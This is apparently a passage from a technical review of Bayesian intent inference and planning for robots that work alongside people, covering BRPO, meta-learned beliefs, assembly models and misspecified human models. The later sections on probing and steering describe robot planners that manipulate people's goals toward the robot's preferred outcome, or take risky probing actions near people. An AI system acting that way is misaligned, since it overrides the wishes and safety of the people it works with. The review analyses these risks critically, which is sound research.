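Lee and colleagues tested BRPO on six simulated tasks. In the task closest to working alongside people, a small vehicle had to get past six pedestrians, three from each side. Each pedestrian walked unsteadily toward a hidden goal at a fixed speed between 0.1 and 1.0 metres per second. The vehicle kept a separate belief about each pedestrian's goal.

This task used a single expert. It predicted that each pedestrian would walk toward the belief-weighted average of their possible goals, and planned a path around them. If a person is equally likely to go left or right, the expert plans for someone walking down the middle, although neither path leads there. BRPO learned to correct the expert's steering and speed and achieved a higher return than both the expert and BPO.

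The reward penalised collisions, but the relative sizes of its penalties would be a concern for use on a street. The penalty was 64.5 for a collision at 0.4 metres per second and 1,000 for leaving the area by the side. If those were the only two options, the policy with the higher return would hit the pedestrian. Better planning cannot fix this, because a planner follows the trade-off the designer specified.

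In the ten-goal maze, the vehicle had to find out which goal was active. It could take noisy readings of its distance to the active goal, and it received a penalty of 50 for each visit to a wrong goal.

| Method | Average return | Reached the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| BRPO | 465.7 | 100% |
| Experts, sensing at random half the time | 409.5 | Not reported |
| Experts, sensing only in the first 150 steps | 416.3 | 96.3% |

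BRPO sensed mainly where paths toward different goals split. The researchers had tuned the 150-step rule by hand, but it still earned 49.4 less reward than BRPO, which is about the penalty for one wrong goal. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the experts not knowing that wrong goals carried a penalty. The result therefore shows that BRPO can correct flawed advice, but not how much it gains from better sensing alone.

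In the door task, each of four doors was open with probability 0.5, which gives 16 possible arrangements. BRPO learned to move quickly to the wall, sense once or twice at close range, where the sensor was most accurate, and drive through the nearest open door.

These arrangements also show why a large bonus for changes in belief made the vehicle crash more often. Crashing into a door that the vehicle knows nothing about rules out eight of the 16 arrangements and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total change of 1. If the bonus is 100 times this change, the crash incurs a penalty of 10 but earns a bonus of 100, the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

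### Small cars and scripted people

All the experiments in the 2020 paper were in simulation. Lee's dissertation adds a physical test with model cars about 50 cm long. A BRPO policy trained only in simulation drove one car, and three others stood in for pedestrians with hidden goals.

The car crossed without a collision in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 for the expert alone. Its successful crossings averaged 12.4 seconds, compared with 18.3 for the expert's. It often started slowly and sped up once the other cars' goals were clear. But the expert was deliberately simple. It always drove at the same speed and assumed that the other cars were standing still, so many methods might have beaten it. The test shows that the policy can run on a real vehicle, although twelve tracking cameras supplied the positions of all the cars.

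In all these tests, the truth lay within the range of possibilities the designers had supplied, so the methods were never tested on a person who wanted something unlisted. The tool orders and working speeds in Nguyen and colleagues' trials were on the robot's list, and so were the goals in the mazes. Some of the BPO tests were a little harder because the true θ could fall between two points on the robot's grid, though never outside the grid's range. Lee explicitly assumes that the prior approximately matches the real world.

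The people also behaved in simple ways. The workers in the tool trials needed a fixed number of time steps for each tool, and the simulated pedestrians kept to their goals. Success in these tests shows that a robot can plan well with a good human model, but not that the model would be good for an ordinary worker.

### Learning the belief from experience

BPO and BRPO need a Bayes filter, and the filter needs a model of the human. Meta-reinforcement learning can replace the hand-built filter with a learned one. It trains an agent on many related tasks so that the agent can adapt quickly to a new one. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a track whose slipperiness the agent has to work out as it goes.

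An early method, RL², feeds past states, actions and rewards into a neural network with memory. The network isn't explicitly trained to compute a belief, but it learns to remember useful evidence because doing so improves its return. VariBAD makes the belief explicit. One network summarises the history as a short list of averages, each with a measure of uncertainty. Other networks use this summary to predict the next state and reward. Training improves these predictions and penalises summaries that differ too much from a fixed prior. The policy receives the summary along with the current state, much as BPO receives b(θ).

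Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, present a related method, CRAFT, which infers the task from states and rewards without using the robot's actions. They tested it on simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pushing an object, with ten jobs for training and five others for testing. SDVT, a third method in the comparison, also trains on imaginary mixtures of subtasks.

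| Success rate | Ten training jobs | Five new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

The learned beliefs were far more useful for familiar jobs than for new ones. Without training on these jobs, CRAFT opened a drawer in 43% of attempts but almost never pulled a lever or placed an object on a shelf. These failures may come from the policy as well as the belief, since a robot can identify a job correctly and still be unable to do it.

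CRAFT also requires an observed reward after each action. A simulator can supply one, but a person working beside a robot arm does not give it a numerical reward each time it moves. A version for work with people would have to learn from their movements or corrections instead.

Learned beliefs can also fail without any obvious sign. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) describes posterior collapse as a common problem in methods like VariBAD, where the learned belief hardly depends on what the agent has seen, so different tasks look alike. An agent can also earn a high return with a poor belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared the internal states of trained agents with the correct Bayesian beliefs. In a task with a cart and a hidden goal, agents came close to the best possible return with or without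 an added prediction module, but the module brought their internal states closer to the correct beliefs.

Learned beliefs can be used with search. *VariBASed* (2026) combines a meta-learned belief with Monte Carlo planning, so the agent can use experience from training and still look ahead from its current situation.

### Large robot models and intent

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers train it on demonstrations, usually after it has learned from large collections of images, text and robot data. Such a model can learn to help a person without anyone writing a list of goals.

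In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind for shared assembly. In one task, a person built a miniature chair, starting with either the seat or the back, and the robot had to hand over the matching screwdriver and bolts. The pretrained model π0.5 completed all ten trials after learning from 100 demonstrations. A model without the general pretraining succeeded only when the person built the parts in one of the two orders.

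Xu and colleagues describe the policy as an average over possible intents:

π(a | o, l) = Σ_θ p(θ | o, l) π(a | o, l, θ)

Here o is what the robot observes and l is the instruction. The formula contains a belief, p(θ | o, l), but the model maps images directly to actions without computing that belief separately. An engineer therefore can't read off a probability for "seat" or combine it with a penalty for bringing the wrong tool.

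The researchers also assume that the current observation alone reveals the person's intent. That is reasonable when the robot can see a half-built chair. But at the bench, a robot that saw only the latest hand movement could not tell a lead of one from a lead of two. Its best policy would be to watch once and then act, with an expected return of 3 instead of 5.29.

#### Help that comes too early

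The assembly robot sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. Xu and colleagues traced this to how the model learns to predict 16 actions at a time, or 1.6 seconds of movement at the speed of the demonstrations. If a demonstrator is waiting but will start a handover half a second later, the training example pairs an image of waiting with the start of the handover. The model then learns that moving is sometimes right even when the person has not held out a hand.

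Carrying out fewer of the predicted actions before looking again reduces the problem but makes the motion less smooth. The researchers instead generated several possible movements, favoured those that stayed near positions where the demonstrators had waited, and gently pulled the arm toward those positions. In a small test with a motionless person, this steering reduced the arm's false starts from about seven in five minutes to none. The arm's average reaction to a real request slowed from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

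Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four predicted actions before looking again, and the other carried out twelve with steering. The steered version was faster and needed fewer restarts, and 11 people preferred it. But it bumped people's hands eight times, while the other version did so once. Seven of those eight bumps happened away from the waiting positions, so the researchers attribute them to the robot looking less often, about every 0.8 seconds instead of every 0.3.

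A Bayes-optimal robot would wait longer if the penalty for a mistake were larger, but the steered robot tends to wait near certain positions regardless of the penalty.

#### Where current systems keep a belief

Some robot models do keep an explicit belief, but not necessarily about the person. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (Bagaria, Sebastian and Patel, 2026) describes a model that stores its belief as a list of 256 numbers and updates it from images, actions and the robot's own sensors. This belief tracks progress on the task rather than what a person might want. It helps the robot remember what it has already done, for example when an object it has placed is no longer in view. In tests without a human partner, this memory raised the success rate from 32.5% to 77.5%. The model takes the goal from the instruction and the first image, and keeps it fixed unless something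 triggers an update.

*Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes a model with an extra output that learns, during training, to predict the position of the collaborator's hand. The paper calls this learning human intention. It may help the model detect useful cues, but a single predicted position doesn't give the probabilities of different goals. For example, a person whose hand is midway between two parts could want either one.

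In *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (2025), Contreras, Chiou and colleagues propose keeping the belief about what the operator intends in a program separate from the large model. A vision-language model and a text model score how relevant each object and place is to the operator's instructions, and the program uses these scores as a prior. When the belief passes a threshold, the robot drives to the likely place and fetches the object.

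This design gives engineers a probability they can inspect and lets them use a large model's general knowledge without having it control the arm. The fixed threshold does not account for the stakes, but because the belief is explicit, the designer could replace the threshold with a calculation of expected return. A model that outputs only movements does not provide the probabilities that calculation needs.

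## How the robot's actions change what the person does

Real people react to a moving arm, whereas the bench example assumes that the person's hand moves the same way whatever the robot does. A robot that plans ahead can use these reactions. Suppose the robot picks up part A and holds it out halfway across the bench. A person who wants A will probably reach for it and a person who wants B will not, so the gesture reveals an existing intent. But someone who was about to use B may decide to start with A because the robot is offering it. And if the arm comes out faster than expected, the person may pull back and from then on wait for the robot to stop before reaching for anything.

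| Effect of the robot's action | What changes | Does a fixed θ still describe the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals an intent | The person's next movement | Yes |
| Changes an intent | Which part the person wants | No |
| Changes trust | How the person responds to the robot from then on | No |

A latent MDP can represent revealing actions because its transition function T_θ(s, a, s′) includes the robot's action a. Holding out A is one such action, since the person's next hand movement then depends strongly on θ. If a person who wants A reaches for it with probability 0.95, and a person who wants B does so with probability 0.05, one reach raises b(A) from 0.5 to 0.95. If the robot only watches, it needs to see two movements to raise b(A) that far.

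The model assumes that the person's intent, θ, is fixed, so it no longer holds if that intent changes. Under this assumption, no action can raise the robot's average belief that the person wants A, because the beliefs it might hold after an observation average out to its present one. Now suppose that a person who wants B switches to A with probability 0.75 when the robot holds A out. The probability that the person wants A then rises from 0.5 to 0.875 before the robot has observed anything. A robot that assumes a fixed θ would see the person reach for A and conclude that they had wanted it from the start, even though its own action may have changed their mind.

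When a person loses trust in the robot, its inference about θ can become unreliable even if θ stays the same. A wary person may keep their hands still whichever part they want, so the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 no longer apply. A mixed-observability MDP can represent changes in both θ and trust.

### Probing for a fixed intent

A robot car can probe a human driver by starting to move into their lane. A cautious driver slows down, while an aggressive one may speed up. If the car waits instead, the driver holds their speed and the car learns nothing. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) built a planner around these reactions in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*. In their model, θ is either "aggressive" or "cautious" and stays fixed for the whole encounter.

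The human model predicts the driver's acceleration from θ, the positions and speeds of the two cars, and the last k actions of both. To fit it, the researchers had ten people drive in a simulator alongside an experimenter who controlled the robot car. Each person drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a cautious one. Prediction errors were large when the model ignored recent actions (k = 0) and levelled off at k = 2, which suggests that drivers responded only to what the robot car had just done.

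The car has a third of a second for each decision, too little to plan over all its future beliefs. The planner therefore freezes the belief while it looks ahead, and adds a bonus to stand in for the value of learning:

V(s) = max_a [R(s, b, a) + λ E‖b′ − b‖₁ + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′)]

R(s, b, a) is the reward averaged over the belief, ‖b′ − b‖₁ adds up the changes in probability across all values of θ, and λ sets the size of the bonus. At the bench, the first look moves the belief from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, a total change of 0.6. The expected change from another look falls to 0.38 at a lead of one and 0.13 at a lead of two. Each look reduces the reward by 1, so a robot with a frozen belief keeps watching while λ times the expected change exceeds 1. Any λ between 2.6 and 7.5 reproduces the Bayes-optimal rule of watching until the lead is two. With a smaller λ, the robot acts too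 early or never looks. A larger λ brings back the problem of the vehicle that crashed into doors to find out whether they were open.

Chen and colleagues ran 200 simulations of each of three scenarios in which the cars started far apart or the robot car was slow. The probing car reached its goal sooner than a car with no bonus, and near-misses (less than one second from a collision at current speeds) occurred in under 2% of runs. The simulated drivers followed the same learned model as the planner, so the results show that probing helps when the human model is right.

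### States where the goals disagree

Some situations reveal much more than others, and a robot can try to bring them about. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, define a critical decision point as a state in which different goals call for clearly different next actions. They measure the disagreement by comparing every pair of goals:

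M(s, h) = Σ_{θ<θ′} D(P(a | s, h, θ), P(a | s, h, θ′))

Here h is the history, and P(a | s, h, θ) is the human model, averaged over all the ways of pursuing θ that the designer has supplied. D is any symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. A state is critical if M exceeds a chosen threshold. With total variation distance as D, M is 0.6 for watching a hand at the bench and 0 when both goals call for the same screwdriver. If four goals call for four different moves, M is 6, because each of the six pairs of goals contributes 1.

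M does not depend on the robot's current belief. The researchers regard this as a strength, because a planner that seeks large changes in its own belief can become certain of the wrong goal. A drawback is that a state that separates two goals the robot has already ruled out scores as high as one that separates the two it is still considering.

The planner simulates alternating robot and human moves and scores each future for progress on the task and for how much it would reveal. The robot takes the first step toward the highest-scoring future, and the planner runs again after the person acts. Ghose and colleagues tested this on the same 30 recipes they used for BALI. The planner looked four moves ahead and considered the five most likely actions at each move, which gives up to 625 futures per decision.

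The robot can finish the steps that don't reveal which dish a cook is making, although it can't make the cook add the revealing ingredient sooner. Suppose the dish could be a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes share, but puts none of them in the pan or the bowl. The cook then has to do something that distinguishes the dishes, such as putting the kale in the pan or the bowl. Fetching the shared ingredients therefore helps the robot identify the dish, and it is useful work for either one.

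In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any.

| Method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.7 |
| Seeking the largest change in belief | 7.0 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.5 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal without steering toward such points | 11.0 |

With the full method, the robot made its last wrong guess around the middle of the meal, earlier than with the other three methods. In two trials with a physical arm, where a researcher played the cook, the full method led to one extra step in one trial and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

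The rules of the task partly explain these numbers. The cook and the robot take turns and neither may wait, so a cook who runs out of shared steps must take a revealing one. A real cook could pause or walk away. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes and never changed their minds. It is also not entirely clear which part of the score is responsible for the results. The paper describes one term as favouring actions that change the belief, but elsewhere says that the same term keeps the robot's actions relevant to the person's goal. Removing either of the two terms made the results worse.

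Ghose and colleagues also tested the idea on an opponent, in a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker knows the hider's possible routes (six to eight in the simulated maps) but not which one the hider is following. When the hider sees the seeker, it makes the same evasive move whatever its route, so the seeker learns nothing about θ from that move. The seeker therefore shows itself just long enough to drive the hider toward a critical point, then moves out of view and watches which way the hider continues.

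This strategy caught a simulated hider sooner than random search or direct pursuit did on all four maps. In a laboratory test where a researcher steered the hider, the seeker needed 27 time steps on average. Random search took 39 steps longer and direct pursuit 24 steps longer. In the simulations, a seeker in direct pursuit often stayed in view, so the hider kept dodging and the seeker could infer little about its route from its movements. A robot arm that hovers in front of a worker could cause the same problem, because the worker would move to avoid the arm rather than to reach for the next part.

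### Asking instead of acting

The robot could also just ask. *Knowing When to Ask* computes which questions a drone should put to its operator when it does not know which obstacles it can fly through:

V(s) = min_U [10 + |U| + E V(s′)]

U is the set of obstacles in the question, s is the drone's information before asking, and s′ is its information after the answer. Each question carries a penalty of 10, plus 1 for each obstacle it mentions. V is zero once all the remaining possibilities lead to the same path, so the drone never asks about an obstacle that could not affect its choice. If two obstacles might matter, asking about both together carries a penalty of 12. Asking about one, and then the other only if necessary, carries an expected penalty of 11 + 11p, where p is the probability that the second question is needed. Separate questions are better only if p is below 1/11, because most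 of the penalty is for interrupting the person.

In three spoken missions with a physical drone, this planner asked 1.3 questions per mission, compared with 2.7 for a drone that asked about everything. Both drones succeeded every time, while a drone that never asked succeeded in only one mission. In simulation, where the scenarios were more varied, the drone that never asked succeeded in 71% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones.

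The method assumes every answer is true and keeps asking until only one path remains, without comparing the value of another question with that of acting on a good guess. At the bench, a truthful answer to "A or B?" guarantees the reward of 10 for a correct delivery, while the best policy without questions has a value of 5.29. The robot should therefore ask at the start if the penalty for asking is less than 4.71. Once the hand has moved twice toward the same part, bringing that part has a value of 8.24, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 1.76.

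When the robot asks a question, it doesn't have to move toward the person, and the person knows what it is trying to find out. But questions take attention, and spoken answers can leave out details. Ghose and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for oatmeal without saying whether to use milk or water, or what to put on top. Actions can fill in these details without many more questions. The drone system has a separate mode that infers intent from movement, but it does not yet switch from watching to asking when it becomes uncertain about that intent.

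### People who give way

All these methods assume that the person's goal does not change. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) starts from a case where changing it would help. A person and a robot are carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor points forward, so the job goes better if the robot faces the door, but the person may prefer the other way round. If they turn the table in opposite directions, it does not move.

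In the model, a person who sees the robot following a different strategy switches to it with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise carries on as before. The robot can see which strategy each of them is following from the way they turn the table. Since α is the only hidden quantity and the model treats it as fixed, the problem is still a latent MDP, with α as θ.

The robot considers five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities and the person refuses to switch at the first disagreement. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average α drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. If the person had switched at the first disagreement, the average would have risen to 0.75. These figures leave out the small chance of a random action that the full model includes. The robot keeps to its own strategy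 as long as a switch seems likely enough to be worth the delay, and otherwise adopts the person's.

The researchers tested the policy online, where people clicked buttons to choose rotations and watched videos of the result instead of working next to a robot. Everyone included in the analysis initially preferred the strategy that the robot treated as worse. With the adaptive robot, 57% switched, compared with 26% in a group where the robot learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that always kept to its own strategy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

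A robot can misjudge how adaptable a person is if its model assumes too short a memory. In a pilot with 30 people, the model assumed that people reacted only to the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching strategies without settling on the same one. When a person returned to their original strategy just after the robot had adopted it, the robot took this as a sign of adaptability. Modelling a three-step memory lets the robot recognise the return as stubbornness.

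Two follow-up experiments suggest that adaptability is less fixed than the model assumes. In one, 43 people did the table task in two parts. Those who had held out in the first part trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them gave way in the second part. In the other experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again, and half of those who had given way now held out. Several explained that they expected the robot to back down because it had done so before. The model doesn't account for what people learn about the robot, because it tracks only the robot's beliefs about the person.

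Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, took the idea to a real arm that people steered with a joystick toward one of two bottles. Here the person's goal θ is hidden as well, because joystick commands are noisy and the paths to the two bottles begin the same way. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and α, and updates it with a prediction step that depends on its own action:

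b′(θ′, α) ∝ P(u | s′, θ′) Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, α, s, a) b(θ, α)

Here u is the joystick command. The sum allows for the possibility that the robot's action a has just changed the person's mind, which makes the model a mixed-observability MDP rather than a latent MDP.

The joystick task also differs from table carrying, where the robot can't finish if the person refuses to cooperate. With a joystick, only the robot moves the arm, so a planner rewarded only for the task would ignore the person completely. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.32 from the reward for each step in which the robot appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the person's. The robot's bottle was worth 11 and the person's was worth 10. Discounting aside, four steps of disagreement would subtract 1.28, more than the 1 point gained by choosing the better bottle.

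Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot, nine ended their last trial at the robot's bottle, and 12 ended at least one of their three trials there. Of the 17 whose robot always followed their lead, 15 kept to their own bottle throughout. Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.9 out of 5, which was higher than trust in a robot that always went to its own bottle and not significantly different from trust in the one that always followed. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

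### What the person believes about the robot

A person who has never worked with a robot arm does not know what it can lift. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong et al., 2020) makes the person's expectations of the robot part of the planning problem. In its task, a person and a robot collect the items on a shopping list that only the person has seen. The list is θ, which stays fixed within a round. The hidden state also includes the robot's estimate of the person's capability and the person's estimate of the robot's capability, both of which change from turn to turn.

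A person's abilities matter even for inferring θ. Someone who never reaches for the bottle of cleaning fluid may not need it, or may be unable to pick it up. A robot without a model of the person's abilities would assume that a person who can't pick it up doesn't need it.

The model treats the person as a Bayesian who counts the robot's successes and failures. A person who starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure expects the robot to succeed half the time, and after seeing three successes in a row, 4/5 of the time. At every step, the planner's reward includes a bonus for how closely this expectation matches the robot's true success rate, calculated as the overlap between the two distributions. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the person expects 50%, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and it rises to 1 when the person's expectation is correct. The robot may use a turn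 to teach the person, for instance by hovering over a packet of sweets to show that it can't pick the packet up.

The researchers tested this with a physical Fetch robot and 28 people, four of whom they excluded for failing a consistency check. Over five rounds, people's expectations of the robot moved closer to its real abilities. Teams with this robot earned more in the last three rounds than teams whose robot inferred only the list, and people said they trusted it more. Ratings of how well the robot understood them did not differ significantly between the two robots. The other robot had neither the capability model nor the bonus, so the study can't show which one helped.

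Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a similar choice between showing the person what the robot can do and taking the best action given what the person knows now. In their experiment, teams did better with a robot that weighed this choice than with one that assumed people would adapt to it completely. Such a robot might also help with the hallway problem, since it can consider what giving in would teach the person.

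### The case against probing and steering

A probe near a moving machine can frighten or hurt someone, and a planner that rewards changes in belief has no reason to avoid this unless fear or danger lowers its reward. The people in the driving study said they felt unsafe when the robot car moved over at close range. Chen and colleagues proposed to limit the bonus by multiplying it by a weight learned from a careful human driver:

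g(s, a) = (n + 0.05) / (n + 5.05)

Here n is the number of times the driver took action a in state s. The weight is about 0.01 for an action the driver never took, 0.5 for one they took five times, and 0.8 for one they took 20 times. In three scenarios where the cars started close together and the robot car was moving fast, the weighted planner had far fewer near-misses than the unweighted one. At an intersection, the unweighted car's near-miss rate exceeded 0.35, the rate that earlier research had derived from film of ordinary city traffic. These results all come from simulation, so it is unknown whether the weighting would have made the participants feel safer.

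The weight also reduces only the incentive to probe, so the planner can still choose a dangerous action that earns reward for some other reason. Chen and colleagues proved that their planner stays close to Bayes-optimal on all but a limited number of steps if λ grows in inverse proportion to the smallest weight. With a smallest weight of 0.01, λ becomes a hundred times larger, which cancels the reduction and restores the full bonus for exactly those actions the careful driver never took. In the experiments they instead used the λ that worked best for the unweighted planner, which avoids this problem but leaves the tests outside the guarantee.

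Another worry is that the robot can gain more by steering the person than by learning what they want, as it does in the bench example. The reward table gives 10 for bringing whichever part the person wants when it arrives. If holding out A persuades three-quarters of the people who wanted B, the probability that A is right rises to 0.875, and the expected reward for bringing it is 6.25. Subtracting 0.5 for the gesture leaves 5.75, more than the 5.29 the robot can expect from watching. Steering follows from the reward once the human model includes persuasion, so nobody has to program it. The designer could score each delivery against what the person wanted before the robot acted. The robot would then gain nothing by steering, since bringing A after the gesture would again have an expected reward of −5, but it would also gain nothing by giving useful advice that changed the person's mind.

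Some advice from a robot is useful. People do choose unstable grasps or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one, and Nikolaidis and colleagues give these as reasons for a robot to disagree. Their argument depends on the robot knowing better, which it didn't in the joystick study, because the researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted first and then declared the other one optimal. Most people still gave way at least once to this arbitrary preference, and their trust in the robot stayed high. High trust is therefore poor evidence that steering serves the person being steered. In the repeated table task, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people were more likely to give way if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. These may well be the people least inclined to object when the robot is wrong.

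The penalty for disagreement limits how long the robot steers against the person, but does not restrict which goal it steers towards. It can also take effect too late. In simulations of the joystick task, users with α = 0, who never changed their minds, still sometimes ended up at the bottle the robot preferred. They had begun by pushing straight ahead, which fits either goal, and the arm was already close to that bottle by the time the robot inferred that they would not change their minds.

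The calibration bonus of Lee and colleagues sets a stricter limit, because it rewards only accurate beliefs about the robot. A bonus for trust would encourage a robot to show people the items it can lift and withhold information about the sweets. Disclosure is another possible limit. In the joystick study, the researchers told people in the adaptive and obedient groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, but did not test whether this warning had any effect. The questionnaires in the joystick and table studies covered trust and collaboration, but not whether people minded being steered.

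## When the person's intent is missing from the model

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return possible with the information available to it. If a robot following this policy hurts somebody, its designer could argue that nobody would have done better without knowing more. The mathematics supports that argument only if five premises are true.

| Premise | How it could fail at the bench |
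|---|---|
| The true θ is in the hypothesis space | The person wants a cloth for some spilled oil, and the robot's list contains only parts |
| The human model gives the right likelihoods | A stiff shoulder makes the person swing left before every reach to the right |
| θ behaves over time as the model assumes | Part A turns out not to fit, and the person switches to B while the arm is on its way |
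| The reward prices harm correctly | A brushed sleeve and a crushed finger both count as −20 |
| The planner is close to optimal | The robot is still computing when the person's hand crosses its path |

These assumptions are common. Ghose and colleagues note in their review of the field that most robots that infer goals from actions start from a fixed list of goals. For their own robot, which prompts people to reveal their goals, they also assume that people act rationally and stick to one task. Likelihoods can be wrong for mundane reasons. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who steers a robot arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal.

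Errors in the reward can change the best policy too. Suppose one wrong delivery in a hundred injures the person, and the designer would assign an injury a reward of −10,000 if asked. The average penalty for a wrong delivery is then about −120, not −20. At a lead of two movements, bringing the part is worth 2.4 instead of 8.2. The robot should wait for a lead of at least three, but a planner that uses −20 will act too early.

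A robot can't detect most of these failures by checking its own forecast. At the bench, for example, the forecast is 5.29 whether or not the model describes the person.

### A part the robot has never heard of

Suppose the person wants part C, which is not on the robot's list. Bringing A or B now earns −20 for certain, and the best available action is to stand aside. The robot gives C a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule cannot raise it.

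If C lies straight ahead, the hand drifts toward A half the time and toward B the other half. The robot still waits for a lead of two, which now takes four movements on average, and then brings a part the person doesn't want. It expected a return of +5.29 and gets −24. When it acts, its belief in the part it brings is 0.94, the same as when the person does want that part.

If C instead lies just behind A, the hand moves toward A with probability 0.8. The robot then acts sooner, after 2.94 movements on average, and gets −22.94. The movements follow the same pattern as those of someone who wants A, so watching for longer would not help.

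An obvious fix is to add a hypothesis called "something else". In this example, it has a prior of 0.10, A and B have priors of 0.45 each, and a person who wants something else is equally likely to move either way.

| Movements seen | b(A) | b(B) | b(something else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A, A | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.076 |
| One each way | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Two each way | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
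| Three each way | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Two movements toward A lower the belief in "something else" to 0.076, because their probability is 0.64 if the person wants A and only 0.25 if the person wants something else. But if the person wants C, their first two movements will still be in the same direction half the time. Bringing the part then has an expected value of 6.1 under the robot's belief, so the robot brings it.

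Solving the Bellman equation with the extra hypothesis gives a slightly more careful policy. The robot brings a part at a lead of two and stands aside if the hand has moved three times each way. The average return for people who want A or B falls only slightly, from 5.29 to 5.12. For a person who wants C, it rises only from −24 to −21, because the robot still brings them a wrong part seven times out of eight.

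Raising the prior for "something else" to 0.30 makes the robot stand aside at once. That protects the person who wants C, but the robot then never brings anyone anything. The extra hypothesis also needs its own likelihood, and the even odds used for it are a guess. If C lies behind A, each movement toward A counts as evidence against "something else", even though "something else" is the correct hypothesis.

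### Why more evidence may not help

With a correct model, a robot that keeps watching will usually find the truth in the end. With a wrong model, the posterior moves toward whichever hypotheses predict the observations least badly. The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₒ p(o) log(p(o) / q(o))

Here p(o) is the true probability of observation o, and q(o) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if p and q are equal for every observation, and positive otherwise. On average, each observation changes the log odds of A over B by the divergence of B minus the divergence of A.

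Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses. That set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then never settle on a fixed division of probability among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much wider class of models that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the smallest divergence from the truth.

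Suppose the person at the bench wants C, which the model omits, and C lies slightly to A's side, so the hand moves toward A 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.16 nats for hypothesis A and 0.30 nats for hypothesis B. Because A predicts the movements better, the robot's belief that the person wants A approaches certainty as it observes more of them, even though the person wants C.

If C lies exactly midway between A and B, both predict equally badly, and the belief neither settles nor stays near 0.5. The lead, which is how many more movements have favored one part than the other, changes at random, and each extra movement of lead multiplies the odds by four. After 100 movements, the robot would be more than 99% sure of A or of B in about three cases out of four. If it kept watching, it would eventually become just as sure of the other part.

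Divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the person's behavior, but not what happens if the robot acts on that hypothesis. Hypothesis A may be the closest available description of a person who wants C, but bringing A still earns −20. The same problem can arise when a person pushes on the robot's arm to correct something the robot has no feature for, because the robot can explain the push only with the features it has.

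A robot's actions also affect which observations it gets. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study an agent that repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates a possibly wrong model. They point out that such an agent's actions don't always converge, so its designer can't count on it settling into consistent behavior, good or bad.

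### What a wrong prior can lose

The prior can also be wrong when every likelihood is right. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out how much reward this can lose. They mainly studied the rule that samples a θ from the belief and acts as if it were true. Compared with the same rule using the right prior, its loss over H decisions is at most

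2H²εB

where ε is the total variation distance between the two priors and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. They also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow as H²ε, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor.

The bound guarantees a small loss only when the error is small and the task is short. With ten decisions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible total reward of 10. With an ε of 0.1, the bound is 20, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 10. The result extends to POMDPs and to planners that draw n samples from the belief for each decision, but the bound is then n times larger. For a search that draws 1,024 samples per decision, the bound is uninformative unless the prior is almost exactly right.

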